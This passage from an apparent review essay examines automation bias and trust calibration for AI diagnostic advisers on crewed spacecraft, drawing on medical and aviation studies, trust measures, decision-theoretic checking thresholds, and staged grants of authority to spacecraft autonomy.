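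Marquez and colleagues recommend making such tools easier to use because this promotes trust. That is sensible for Playbook, which worked reliably throughout, but it could be harmful for an adviser that is sometimes wrong. If a cleaner screen makes a crew trust a diagnosis more without making the diagnosis more accurate, their trust becomes less well calibrated.

### What people do with wrong advice

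Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. Linda Skitka and colleagues, who worked with Kathleen Mosier on early studies of the problem, concluded that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, quotes this influential conclusion.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

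| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had full authority and could see the images for themselves, yet the very experienced ones misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble the weeks of nearly perfect advice the HERA crews received, which would give anyone good reason to stop checking.

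*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that found a similar pattern. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (presumably in odds), but wrong advice made people less accurate than with no advice. Non-specialists and junior trainees were more likely to agree with wrong advice. This matters for a spacecraft because a crew of four can't include a specialist in every system on board.

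Clinicians also accept wrong advice when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in about a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent this led to drugs the patient didn't need.

Supporters of unrestricted advice also have good evidence. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that covered 5,264 readings in which pathologists had help from an AI model. In 477 of them, the pathologist's diagnosis changed from wrong to right with the AI's help. The model was wrong in only 120. Even if all 120 errors had misled someone, corrections would have outnumbered them about four to one.

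The two radically different results are compatible, because the AI was wrong in 2.3 percent of the pathology readings and in 30 percent of the last 40 mammograms. Let a be the chance that a piece of advice is wrong, G the accuracy people gain from right advice, and L the accuracy they lose from wrong advice. Advice helps on average only if

(1 − a) × G > a × L.

If right advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 50, an assistant has to be right more than five times out of six to improve accuracy overall. It might meet that threshold easily for familiar faults but fall well short for a fault its designers never considered, and a good average would then hide the cases in which the crew most need protection.

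People also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with a language model and 74 percent for those without, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who used the model missed most of what it could have contributed, perhaps partly because they didn't know how to question it.

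*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the physicians had the patient in front of them and could ask their own questions. An astronaut looking at a diagnosis of a sealed pump may have no comparable second source.

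Advice therefore carries some authority in practice, though how much varies widely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This suggests that designers can reduce an adviser's authority by making its answers easier to check, without making it less capable.

### What a fluent answer changes

Daphne originally matched questions to templates, so it could answer only those its programmers had anticipated. This was a nuisance, but it failed obviously when a crew member asked about something outside its knowledge. A language model now handles the conversation, and language models can reply fluently to almost any question. Selva's team reduces the risk that the crew will miss a failure by drawing most answers from the knowledge graph. With a less constrained assistant, the crew could lose a useful sign that they had reached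 the limit of what it could do.

People also rely on signs of doubt when judging each other's advice. An engineer in Houston who is unsure about a valve will usually hesitate or say so, but a language model may describe a wrong diagnosis as smoothly as a right one. Any reasons it adds can seem like independent support, but they come from the same model and may contain the same mistake.

Some evidence for this comes from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. *AI Consilium* concludes that researchers should judge persuasiveness and correctness separately. Another study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), states its conclusion in its title.

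*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared physicians who received wrong advice from a language model with others whose advice was free of errors. Its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants. A trial like this can measure the harm that wrong advice does, but not whether fluency adds to it, because both groups read fluent prose. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to give people the same wrong diagnosis in two forms, for example as "Pump 2 failure" and as a well-written paragraph.

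Until someone does, designers should probably assume that fluency adds to the problem, because it is easy to put a short diagnosis and its supporting readings before the prose.

### Four limits for an adviser

On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the International Space Station indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking into the cabin from the cooling system. Software shut off ventilation, and the crew isolated themselves in the Russian segment. Controllers on the ground saw none of the other signs they would expect from a leak. They traced the alarm to a faulty data unit and cleared it by switching the unit off and on. Air measurements found no ammonia.

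A crew near Mars would have to do this detective work themselves. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) proposes an assistant for such a case. The assistant asks the crew whether they noticed signs such as irritation, haze or unusual noise. A small flying robot already stationed in the sealed module then inspects the suspect equipment with cameras and an ammonia sensor. The assistant explains how the new evidence changes the ranking of possible causes, and the crew can accept, modify, decline or postpone its suggestions.

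The assistant can request information, but it can't change the state of the vehicle. A separate program carries out any reset, and only after the crew authorise it, unless it is an emergency action that engineers approved in advance. A restricted command list works on the same principle. The team has shown the parts working together once, with mock equipment and a simulated ammonia reading, but hasn't tested whether crews make better decisions with the assistant.

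Still, the proposal and the evidence on automation bias point to four limits. In the example of a suspected leak in ventilation line 3, they might look like this:

| Limit | What the crew would see |
|---|---|
| Stated scope | The diagnosis covers the four ventilation lines but not the hatch seals |
| Visible evidence | The pressure readings behind the diagnosis, and a flow reading that doesn't fit |
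| Link to the approved procedure | The original text, open at the step that confirms which line is leaking |
| A way to decline | Options to reject or postpone the advice; the valve stays open unless the crew approve |

Stating an assistant's scope matters because software that matches signatures may pick the nearest known fault when the real one isn't in its database. It needs to be able to report that nothing fits. However, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) also reports that false negatives increase when an AI withholds some of its answers. People may take the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing is wrong, so the screen should distinguish "no leak found" from "cause unknown" and "sensor not working". Lopez-Francos and colleagues keep such results separate, and their assistant doesn't declare the module safe just because the robot found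 no ammonia in one spot.

The crew need to see the evidence as well as the assistant's explanation of it. They should see the source and time of each reading, and any readings that count against the diagnosis. An adviser can steer people by choosing what to show them, so the crew must also be able to call up readings it didn't select. Ideally, at least one check would use a separate instrument, such as a hand-held pressure gauge, because the assistant and the main display may rely on the same faulty sensor.

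The link to an approved procedure protects the crew if a language model invents, reorders or omits steps. The assistant should find and open the text that engineers validated, and show any summary beside it. The link doesn't help if the diagnosis is wrong, because the crew would then follow an approved procedure for a fault they don't have. Where possible, the procedure should therefore begin with a step that would expose the mistake, such as briefly isolating line 3 to see whether the pressure stops falling.

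If an assistant's advice takes effect when nobody answers, the software is no longer just an adviser. The crew also need something to fall back on when they decline advice, such as the emergency chart in HERA, which works without Daphne. Pilots who want to keep control should be able to work from the chart first and consult the assistant afterwards. They would sometimes reject good advice this way, as the physicians in the 2024 trial apparently did, so the assistant should be able to raise the advice again if new readings strengthen the case for it.

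All four limits take time to use, so an adviser is the wrong tool when a leak leaves the crew only two minutes to respond. For such emergencies, the designers should instead have the crew practise a drill or let verified software close the valve.

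## How trust calibration is tested and what improves it

The HERA trials of Daphne-AT couldn't test calibration because the assistant was nearly always right. A calibration test has to show whether a crew relies on an assistant more when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers can ask users what they think of the system, record what they do with its output, or measure their physiological responses while they use it.

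### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most popular trust questionnaire in 2000, and the trust scores in the Daphne-AT and Playbook trials came from it. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7. Five of the statements express distrust, so researchers usually reverse those ratings before adding up all 12, for a total between 12 and 84.

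Critics object to the scale's wording. An engineer can say whether a pump monitor is reliable, but it is odd to ask her whether it is "deceptive" or "underhanded". *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) found similar statements in a later scale adapted from Jian's. An engineer with no opinion of the monitor might rate every statement 4 and score 48. If she instead rates the "deceptive" and "underhanded" statements 1 because software has no motives, she scores 54, although her trust in the monitor is the same. Effects like this may partly explain why *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings.

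The evidence for the wording is also weak. According to the expert review in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), Jian's team tested single words, then published statements without reporting how they turned the words into statements. It is unclear whether they tested the statements.

Adding the ratings into one total also assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate their trust. The answers fitted two factors, trust and distrust, better than a single scale. This is plausible, because an astronaut can be confident in a leak detector and also wary of it. If she gives all 12 statements a 6, she scores 52, almost the same as the person with no opinion. Researchers who report trust and distrust separately can tell these two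 people apart.

Scores from different trust questionnaires aren't interchangeable. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared Jian's scale with one based on Lee and See's theory of trust and concluded that they measure different things.

Even a perfect questionnaire would measure how much people trust an assistant, but not whether that trust is calibrated, because nobody knows which score between 12 and 84 would be appropriate for an assistant that is right 85 percent of the time. Researchers can only check whether scores fall when the assistant gets worse.

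### Accepting, checking and overriding

Behaviour is closer to what matters for safety than questionnaire answers are. Researchers can count how often people accept, check or override a recommendation, and time how long they take. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of 30 years of research, notes that questionnaire answers don't perfectly match how much people actually rely on a system, and recommends measuring both.

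*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Colorado study in which participants looked for troop movements in satellite data with the help of an automated classifier. The researchers logged how many of its classifications each person opened for review or ignored, how long they studied the evidence, and how often they agreed or went back for a second look.

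Such records are easy to collect during real work, but they don't show whether someone accepted a diagnosis because they trusted it or because they had no time to check it. The difference matters because someone who trusts too much might need training, while someone who is overloaded might need a second person to help.

### Estimating trust from the body

A questionnaire interrupts the work, so researchers have tried to estimate trust from signals that sensors can record continuously. *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (2018) describes an early attempt with 48 adults that used brain activity and skin conductance to estimate trust.

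Researchers at the University of Colorado have since applied the idea to spacecraft tasks. In *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (2025), ten people, mostly students, worked with an automated assistant to maintain life support in a simulated deep-space habitat. They wore sensors for heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements. Each completed 15 trials of 50 to 95 seconds, and in four randomly chosen trials the assistant recommended the wrong response. After every trial they filled in Jian's questionnaire, and the researchers built a statistical model to predict the score from the sensor data.

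To test the model, the researchers fitted it to data from nine people and predicted the tenth person's scores, repeating this for each person. They measured accuracy with Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The trust model reached 0.58, which means its typical error was about 65 percent of the standard deviation of the scores. This result is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used all ten people's data to choose which signals to include.

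Rindfuss and colleagues used more sensors, including two kinds of brain measurement, and asked 12 participants to report their trust on a slider every 45 seconds. Their model reached a Q² of 0.64 on trials left out of its training data, but those trials came from the same 12 people. The model used about 320 predictors on average, and a version fitted to all the data included age, race and personality scores. In a group of 12, such details can almost identify an individual, so the model may partly have learned who tends to trust machines. It did worst for people whose trust changed sharply, although detecting sudden changes is the main reason to measure trust continuously.

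The deeper limitation is that these models predict how people would answer a questionnaire. An astronaut who calmly accepts a wrong diagnosis may have the same pulse as one who calmly accepts a right one. To detect overtrust, the ship would also need an independent estimate of whether the diagnosis is right, and if that estimate were good, the ship should probably show it directly to the crew.

Acting on such readings could make calibration worse. In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose an assistant that adapts its explanations to the user's stress, workload and emotions. When the AI performs poorly, they suggest, among other responses, a reassuring explanation to recover the user's trust. This seems backwards for a spacecraft, where the crew should trust the assistant less when it performs poorly.

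### A crew that accepts 70 percent of the errors

A crew can look well calibrated on average and still miss most of an assistant's mistakes. Suppose an assistant makes 200 diagnoses and gets 170 right.

| | Crew accept | Crew reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Diagnosis wrong | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 181 | 19 | 200 |

The crew accept 90.5 percent of the diagnoses, which is close to the assistant's accuracy of 85 percent, but they accept 21 of the 30 wrong ones (70 percent). More than half of the diagnoses they reject are right.

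Signal detection theory gives a better measure. Suppose each diagnosis gives the crew an impression of how sound it is, and they accept it if the impression is strong enough. Right diagnoses seem sounder on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of right diagnoses accepted) − z(share of wrong diagnoses accepted)

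Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For this crew,

d′ = z(160/170) − z(21/30) ≈ 1.565 − 0.524 ≈ 1.04.

A d′ of 0 would mean that the crew couldn't tell right diagnoses from wrong ones at all. At 1.04 they can, but not well. If someone showed them one right and one wrong diagnosis side by side, they would pick the right one about 77 percent of the time. (The calculation assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width.)

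d′ measures the crew's ability to spot errors separately from their general willingness to accept advice, so we can also use it to estimate what happens if a trainer just tells them to be more suspicious. If they set their standard for accepting a diagnosis halfway between the two averages, they accept only about nine of the 30 wrong diagnoses, but they also reject about 51 of the right ones, up from ten. To catch more errors without rejecting more good advice, they need better evidence or more skill at reading it.

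Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar separation, dividing the loss from poor decisions into a part that comes from relying on the AI too much or too little and a part that comes from failing to tell cases apart. Their benchmark is a rational decision-maker facing the same task. If the evidence available to the crew in the example was good enough to expose every error, 11 of the 21 errors they missed came from relying on the AI too much, because they rejected only 19 diagnoses when 30 were wrong. The other ten came from failing to tell cases apart, because ten of the diagnoses they rejected were right.

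If all mistakes are equally harmful, the crew's judgement adds nothing. The crew responds correctly to 169 diagnoses, accepting 160 right ones and rejecting nine wrong ones, but would respond correctly to 170 by accepting every diagnosis. Its rejections are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong diagnosis does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it often will.

### When to accept a diagnosis without checking

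A crew can also check a diagnosis before deciding, and whether they should depends on how much they lose by checking. Let p be the chance that the diagnosis is right, C the loss from checking it and E the loss from acting on it if it is wrong. Suppose for now that a check catches every error.

If the crew accept without checking, their expected loss is (1 − p) × E. If they check, they lose C. They should therefore accept unchecked when

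(1 − p) × E < C,

which is the same as

p > 1 − C/E.

Suppose a check takes four minutes and a wrong diagnosis wastes 40. The crew should accept a diagnosis unchecked only if the assistant is right more than 1 − 4/40, or 90 percent, of the time. An assistant that is right 85 percent of the time falls below that threshold, so the crew should check. If a wrong diagnosis wastes only 20 minutes, the threshold drops to 80 percent and they should accept. If a wrong diagnosis could damage the ship and the crew count it as equivalent to losing 4,000 minutes, the threshold rises to 99.9 percent.

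The p in this formula is the chance that the particular diagnosis is right. Suppose 100 of the 200 diagnoses concern familiar faults and 100 concern unusual ones, and the assistant gets 99 of the familiar ones and 71 of the unusual ones right. Its overall accuracy is still 85 percent. If an error loses the crew 40 minutes, their choices compare as follows.

| Policy | Time lost over 200 diagnoses |
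|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1,200 minutes |
| Check everything | 800 minutes |
| Accept familiar faults, check unusual ones | 440 minutes |

The last policy saves 360 minutes compared with checking everything, even though the assistant hasn't improved. A crew can get this benefit from calibration only if they can tell which faults are unusual for the assistant.

Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches a fraction k of them, the threshold becomes

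p > 1 − C/(k × E).

The crew in the example catch 30 percent of errors when they check, so k is 30 percent. If a check takes four minutes and an error wastes 40, the threshold is about 67 percent. The crew should accept any diagnosis for which the assistant is at least that reliable, because checking it would take more time than it saves. Ordering them to check more often would therefore be a mistake until they have a better check.

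If a leak will become fatal before the crew can finish a check, checking is as harmful as being wrong, and the threshold for acting without a check falls to zero. In that case, the crew need a drill that works without a diagnosis.

### Designing a sound test

To measure a crew's d′, or how well it tells correct diagnoses from wrong ones, researchers have to plant wrong diagnoses, since waiting for natural ones could take years. They should also plant faults that the assistant doesn't report, and correct diagnoses that look strange. Without the strange ones, a crew that rejected anything unusual would appear to have good judgment. Each planted error must leave some trace in the readings the crew can call up, or the crew could catch it only by luck.

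Realistic failure rates are hard to achieve in experiments. The assistant in the Colorado habitat was wrong in 27 percent of trials, and the satellite classifier was wrong 16 or 33 percent of the time, depending on the session. Such rates produce plenty of errors to analyse, but they make participants suspicious. A crew whose assistant errs once in 50 diagnoses has much less reason to check each one. Giving each crew a long run of good advice followed by one or two errors would be more realistic, but researchers would then need many more crews.

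Tests should also vary the time pressure, for example by giving some crews ten minutes to deal with a leak and others two. A crew that catches the assistant's error when it has ten minutes may accept the same error when it has two, and designers need to know which errors crews miss under pressure.

Repeated sessions can show how trust changes with experience. Rindfuss and colleagues brought participants back on four separate days, but told them they would work with a different system each time, so the sessions can't show how trust in one system grows over weeks. A current University of Colorado Boulder project aims to study how operators' trust changes when a system's reliability shifts, in warehouse and aviation settings. The equivalent on a long space mission might be a sensor that slowly degrades after the crew have had months to learn that it works.

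The participants should be trained crews, because the trials of Daphne-AT suggest that students and professionals can respond very differently. They should also have something to lose. The Colorado researchers paid a bonus for every second that the habitat's air stayed within limits and deducted money when it didn't, which is a mild substitute for danger but better than having nothing at stake.

Researchers need to measure how well the crew and the assistant each perform alone, or they can't tell whether the combination is better than either. They should also measure performance separately from preference, because people may prefer the version that misleads them. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) set out to separate the two in a spaceflight simulator.

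### Explanations and confidence displays

Dutta and colleagues found that explanations can help when a diagnosis is uncertain, but the medical studies show that explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies in which making an assistant's stated confidence accurate didn't have the expected benefit. Stated confidence is accurate if, for example, about 80 of 100 diagnoses given with 80 percent confidence turn out to be right. In one study, people tended to do better when the displayed confidence was skewed too high or too low. In another, confidence scores helped, but it made no difference whether they were accurate.

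Nalisnick and colleagues point to an explanation by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez. The person often has information that the AI lacks, so a confidence score that is accurate on average can be too high or too low once that information is considered. Suppose the assistant marks 100 leak diagnoses as 80 percent certain. The crew have already heard a hiss in 50 of these cases, and 95 percent of those diagnoses are right. They have heard nothing in the other 50, and only 65 percent of those are right. The score matches the overall average of 80 percent, but it is 15 points too high in the cases where the crew have reason to doubt the diagnosis. The remedy is to make the score accurate separately for cases in which the crew are confident and cases in which they are doubtful.

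Exaggerating the displayed confidence would be risky on a spacecraft, even though skewed scores sometimes worked. The right amount of exaggeration would depend on the person and the task, and a crew who found out would have good reason to ignore the display.

Older experiments on people working with AI had less encouraging results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 of them in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combinations tended to fall short in decision-making tasks, and to do better than either alone where people already outperformed the AI. Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference on average.

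The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence of how good today's AI is. The problem they reveal may persist, because it comes from how people choose when to follow the AI. People who are better than the AI at a task can presumably spot its mistakes more easily. As assistants improve, crews may therefore get worse at supervising them, even while overall results get better.

### Forced checks and practice with failures

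A designer can also change the procedure so that the crew have to think before they accept the AI's answer. In the best-known test, a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several such designs with ordinary explanations. One design made people give their own answer before they saw the AI's, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

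This result is a reason not to choose an assistant by how much the crew like it. It also suggests using forced checks sparingly, because annoyed crews will look for ways around them. The checking threshold gives a reasonable rule for when to use them. For example, the system could require the crew to commit to their own diagnosis first when an error would be serious and the fault is unusual, but not for routine work such as changing a filter.

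AI researchers have studied practice with failures less, but one older experiment is unusually relevant to spaceflight. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated life-support system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its later recommendations more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it might fail, but even they didn't check everything they should have.

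For modern robots, Webb and Hunt propose pre-mission training that teaches teams where a robot is likely to fail. They note that nobody knows whether this works best hours, days or weeks beforehand. On a voyage to Mars, the crew would have to remember the training for months or repeat it on board. An assistant could occasionally run drills in which it gives wrong diagnoses, provided the crew always learned afterwards which ones were planted. Crews who suspected a drill during a real emergency might lose time, so a drill should never involve an urgent alarm.

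Showing the crew the evidence, asking them for their own diagnosis and having them practise with failures could all raise d′, because these measures help them tell good advice from bad. A general warning mainly makes the crew reject more advice, both good and bad.

### Calibration as lost reward

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, avoid asking what people feel and measure what poor calibration costs. Let G be the total reward a team would have earned by making the best decision every time, and g the reward it actually earned. The trust calibration distance is

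T = G − g.

A team with perfect calibration has a distance of 0, and every poor decision increases it. Henrique and Santos calculated the distance for three existing experiments in which a person made the final decision after seeing an AI's opinion. In all three, the team earned less than the AI would have earned alone. The table shows some of their totals as percentages.

| Task | AI alone | Person with AI |
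|---|---|---|
| Predict whether someone would want a second date | 70.0% correct | 63.9% correct |
| Estimate the risk that a released defendant breaks the terms | 60.3 points out of 100 | 57.8 points out of 100 |
| Diagnose bowel lesions on video | 86.6% correct | 84.7% correct |

The 21 endoscopists in the third experiment were right 80.3 percent of the time before they saw the AI's opinion. The AI therefore helped them, but they would have done even better by always following it. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average.

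Henrique and Santos then used contextual bandits, algorithms that learn from past rewards which choice works best in which circumstances. For each case, an algorithm estimated the best answer, and the person's or the AI's opinion counted as trustworthy if it matched that answer. The best algorithm for each dataset would have increased the team's total reward by about 50 percent in the dating task, 14 to 18 percent in the defendant task and 31 percent in the endoscopy task, where it would have been right about 96 percent of the time.

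The increase assumes that people would have followed the indicator, but nobody in the experiments saw it. An astronaut who doesn't know when to trust an assistant may also not know when to trust the indicator. No algorithm was best on all three datasets, and one of the others would have done worse than the endoscopists did without AI. The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each decision was right, but a crew may never find out which part caused a fault that went away by itself.

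The distance is also a doubtful measure of trust. If the crew and the assistant both misdiagnose a fault because the only sensor has failed, T increases even though the crew had no better opinion to trust. The framework of Guo and colleagues handles this case better because it separates bad reliance from a lack of usable information. T is still useful for comparing two versions of an assistant on the same faults, since it measures the damage in units that matter to a mission planner.

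### When the crew know something the software can't see

If people are poor at deciding when to follow an AI, one solution is to have software assign each case to the person or the AI. Nalisnick and colleagues analyse this kind of delegation mathematically. A program they call the rejector compares the AI's chance of being right with the person's and gives the case to whichever is more likely to be right. To do this well, it needs information about where each is better, and that information must be as detailed as the person's expertise.

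This becomes impossible when the person relies on information the rejector doesn't have. Suppose the assistant is right about one pattern of pressure readings 80 percent of the time. In half of these cases an astronaut can hear a valve chattering, and she is right 95 percent of the time. In the other half she hears nothing and is right 55 percent of the time. Her average is 75 percent, so a rejector that has only the pressure readings will always choose the assistant and be right 80 percent of the time. If the astronaut took the cases in which she heard the valve and left the rest to the assistant, they would be right 87.5 percent of the time, assuming the assistant is equally accurate with or without the noise. More training data won't close this gap, because the data doesn't record the noise.

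This supports giving the crew a way to take a case back from the software, or at least to tell it what they have noticed. It doesn't support always taking cases back, because the astronaut gains only if she can recognise which of her impressions are informative.

Another approach is to combine the crew's and the assistant's opinions. Knowledge that only one of them has is then an advantage, because it adds new evidence. But if both have looked at the same readings, simply combining their opinions counts that evidence twice. Suppose the assistant is 90 percent sure of a leak, or odds of 9 to 1, and an astronaut who is right 80 percent of the time agrees. If her opinion is independent, the odds become 36 to 1, or about 97 percent. If she has only read the same gauge, her agreement adds little or nothing, and the probability should stay near 90 percent.

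Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this problem in experiments. In one, people and the AI saw the same images, and across nearly 29,000 human classifications, the AI with the most accurate confidence scores never produced the best combined results. The most accurate scores did produce the best results when the researchers simulated a person who knew only a patient's age, sex and the location of a skin lesion, while the AI saw only the picture. The simulated person was a statistical model, so this result is better evidence for the theory than for how a doctor or an astronaut would behave. It is another reason for spacecraft designers to give the crew an instrument that doesn't send its data to the assistant.

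### Whether trust is the wrong target

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers focus too much on trust calibration. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in a foggy trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She follows it, finds no shelter from the storm, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the recommendation was justified because the left path was shorter, but she needed a path with shelter.

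Benk and Sokol start from decision theory's distinction between small-world problems, where the options, possible outcomes and goals are known even if the probabilities aren't, and large-world problems, where some of these are unknown or can't be known. Measuring calibration requires knowing when the system's output is correct, which they think is often impossible in a large world. The person's goals may also change during the decision, partly because of what the AI tells her.

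They add that following advice is only one way of dealing with uncertainty. The hiker could wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone with more experience. A study that records only whether she accepted the recommendation can't show whether she considered these alternatives. Benk and Sokol would like AI to help people work out their goals and options and choose a strategy, as well as recommend an answer.

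The objection applies to spacecraft. An assistant may be right that ventilation line 3 is leaking and recommend closing its valve. But if the leak is slow and an engine burn is due in five minutes, it may be better to wait until after the burn to close the valve. A crew who accept the diagnosis are calibrated about the leak, but may still make a bad decision by closing the valve immediately.

Defenders of calibration can reply that this calls for a fuller description of the decision. Guo and colleagues' framework uses explicit payoffs and a rational benchmark, and researchers could add waiting, checking and turning back as options. The checking threshold already gives the crew one option besides accepting and rejecting. Benk and Sokol answer that such a framework works only when somebody has already settled the options and goals, which is the hard part of a large-world decision.

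Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems but object to using it as a general measure of good decisions. They are right about decisions such as whether to abandon a mission, where the crew may disagree about what they are trying to achieve. But many of the questions a crew would ask an assistant have definite answers. If the question is whether line 3 is leaking, for example, engineers can find out afterwards or plant the fault themselves. If researchers stopped measuring calibration on these questions, they would have no way to discover that a crew accepts 70 percent of an assistant's errors.

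Webb and Hunt offer a more practical alternative to maximising trust. They aim for enough trust for the task, and allow for changing the task when there isn't enough. If a crew don't trust an assistant to close valves, the assistant could go back to suggesting which valve to close, which requires less trust. But people can trust a machine enough to work with it even when it doesn't deserve that trust, so this approach still needs a separate measure of how well the machine performs.

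A test can cover part of what Benk and Sokol care about. Researchers could plant cases in which the assistant's diagnosis is right but its recommended action is unwise, such as closing the valve just before the burn. Independent flight controllers would then judge the crew's decision without knowing how it turned out. A crew that accepted the diagnosis but postponed the action would do well, whereas if researchers only counted accepted recommendations, they would score the same crew as having distrusted good advice.

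## How much evidence should precede a grant of authority

Suppose a crew works well with an assistant that suggests which valve to close during a leak. If its designers then want to let it close the valve itself, someone must first decide how good its record has to be.

It is hard to settle how much evidence an AI system should need before it is given authority, because the best evidence comes from letting the system act. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) call this problem a "trust gap", citing *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* by Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022). AI systems get few chances to be tested because people don't trust them, and people won't trust them without more testing.

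The usual way out is to grant authority in steps, with a little more at stake each time. For the leak software, the steps might be:

| Stage | What engineers can learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether the software picks the right valve in thousands of varied leaks | Whether real leaks, sensors and valves behave like the model |
| Hardware tests | Whether it runs fast enough on the flight computer and works with real equipment | How it copes with faults nobody thought to create, and what a crew will do with it |
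| Human-in-the-loop trials | Whether crews understand it, catch its errors and can take over | How crews behave after months of good service, with their lives at stake |
| Shadow mode | What it would have done on live data from a real flight | What would have happened next if it had acted |
| Action with consent | Whether its commands work in flight, and which ones the crew refuse | How it would perform if nobody filtered its requests |
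| Action subject to veto | Whether the crew notice a wrong action and stop it in time | How it handles rare faults that haven't happened yet |

### Tests on the ground

The 2026 framework covers the first two stages in the most detail. It mainly requires that tests run in a closed loop, so that the software's decisions affect the data it receives next. Engineers often feed software recorded data instead. If the leak software closes valve 3 during such a test, the recorded data still reflect an open valve, so the software bases its next decision on the wrong cabin conditions.

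Hobbs and colleagues applied the framework to a small neural network that steered a CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. The network had to keep a sensor pointing in an assigned direction but never within 45 degrees of the Sun. The team ran thousands of simulations, then ten tests with the flight processor connected to a simulator, then eight with a copy of the satellite's attitude control board added.

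The processor tests exposed two problems that would have been much harder to fix in orbit. The software calculated pointing commands incorrectly and sent them too often for the satellite to settle in between.

In flight, the network correctly turned the sensor away when the Sun came close. The ground tests matched the flight well, but the team made the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The match is good evidence that the simulators represent the satellite accurately, but weaker evidence that engineers could have predicted the flight in advance. The hardware tests also didn't include deliberate faults, such as a broken sensor, which a crew would care about most.

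The team also tried a watchdog, a statistical model that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the network will keep meeting its requirements. On the flight data, the prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250. Nearly six minutes' warning could be very useful to a crew that might have to take over. But this was one flight, under conditions that resembled the watchdog's training data, and an unfamiliar fault would be a harder test.

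### Trials with people and with live data

The framework recommends human-in-the-loop trials while the system is still a prototype and designers can easily change the interface. These trials can show how operators set limits on the software, how authority passes between the two, and how much workload this creates. Operators can later train on the same equipment. But the CubeSat had no crew, and the case study reports no trial with human operators. Tests with planted failures would have to supply evidence of how operators work with the system.

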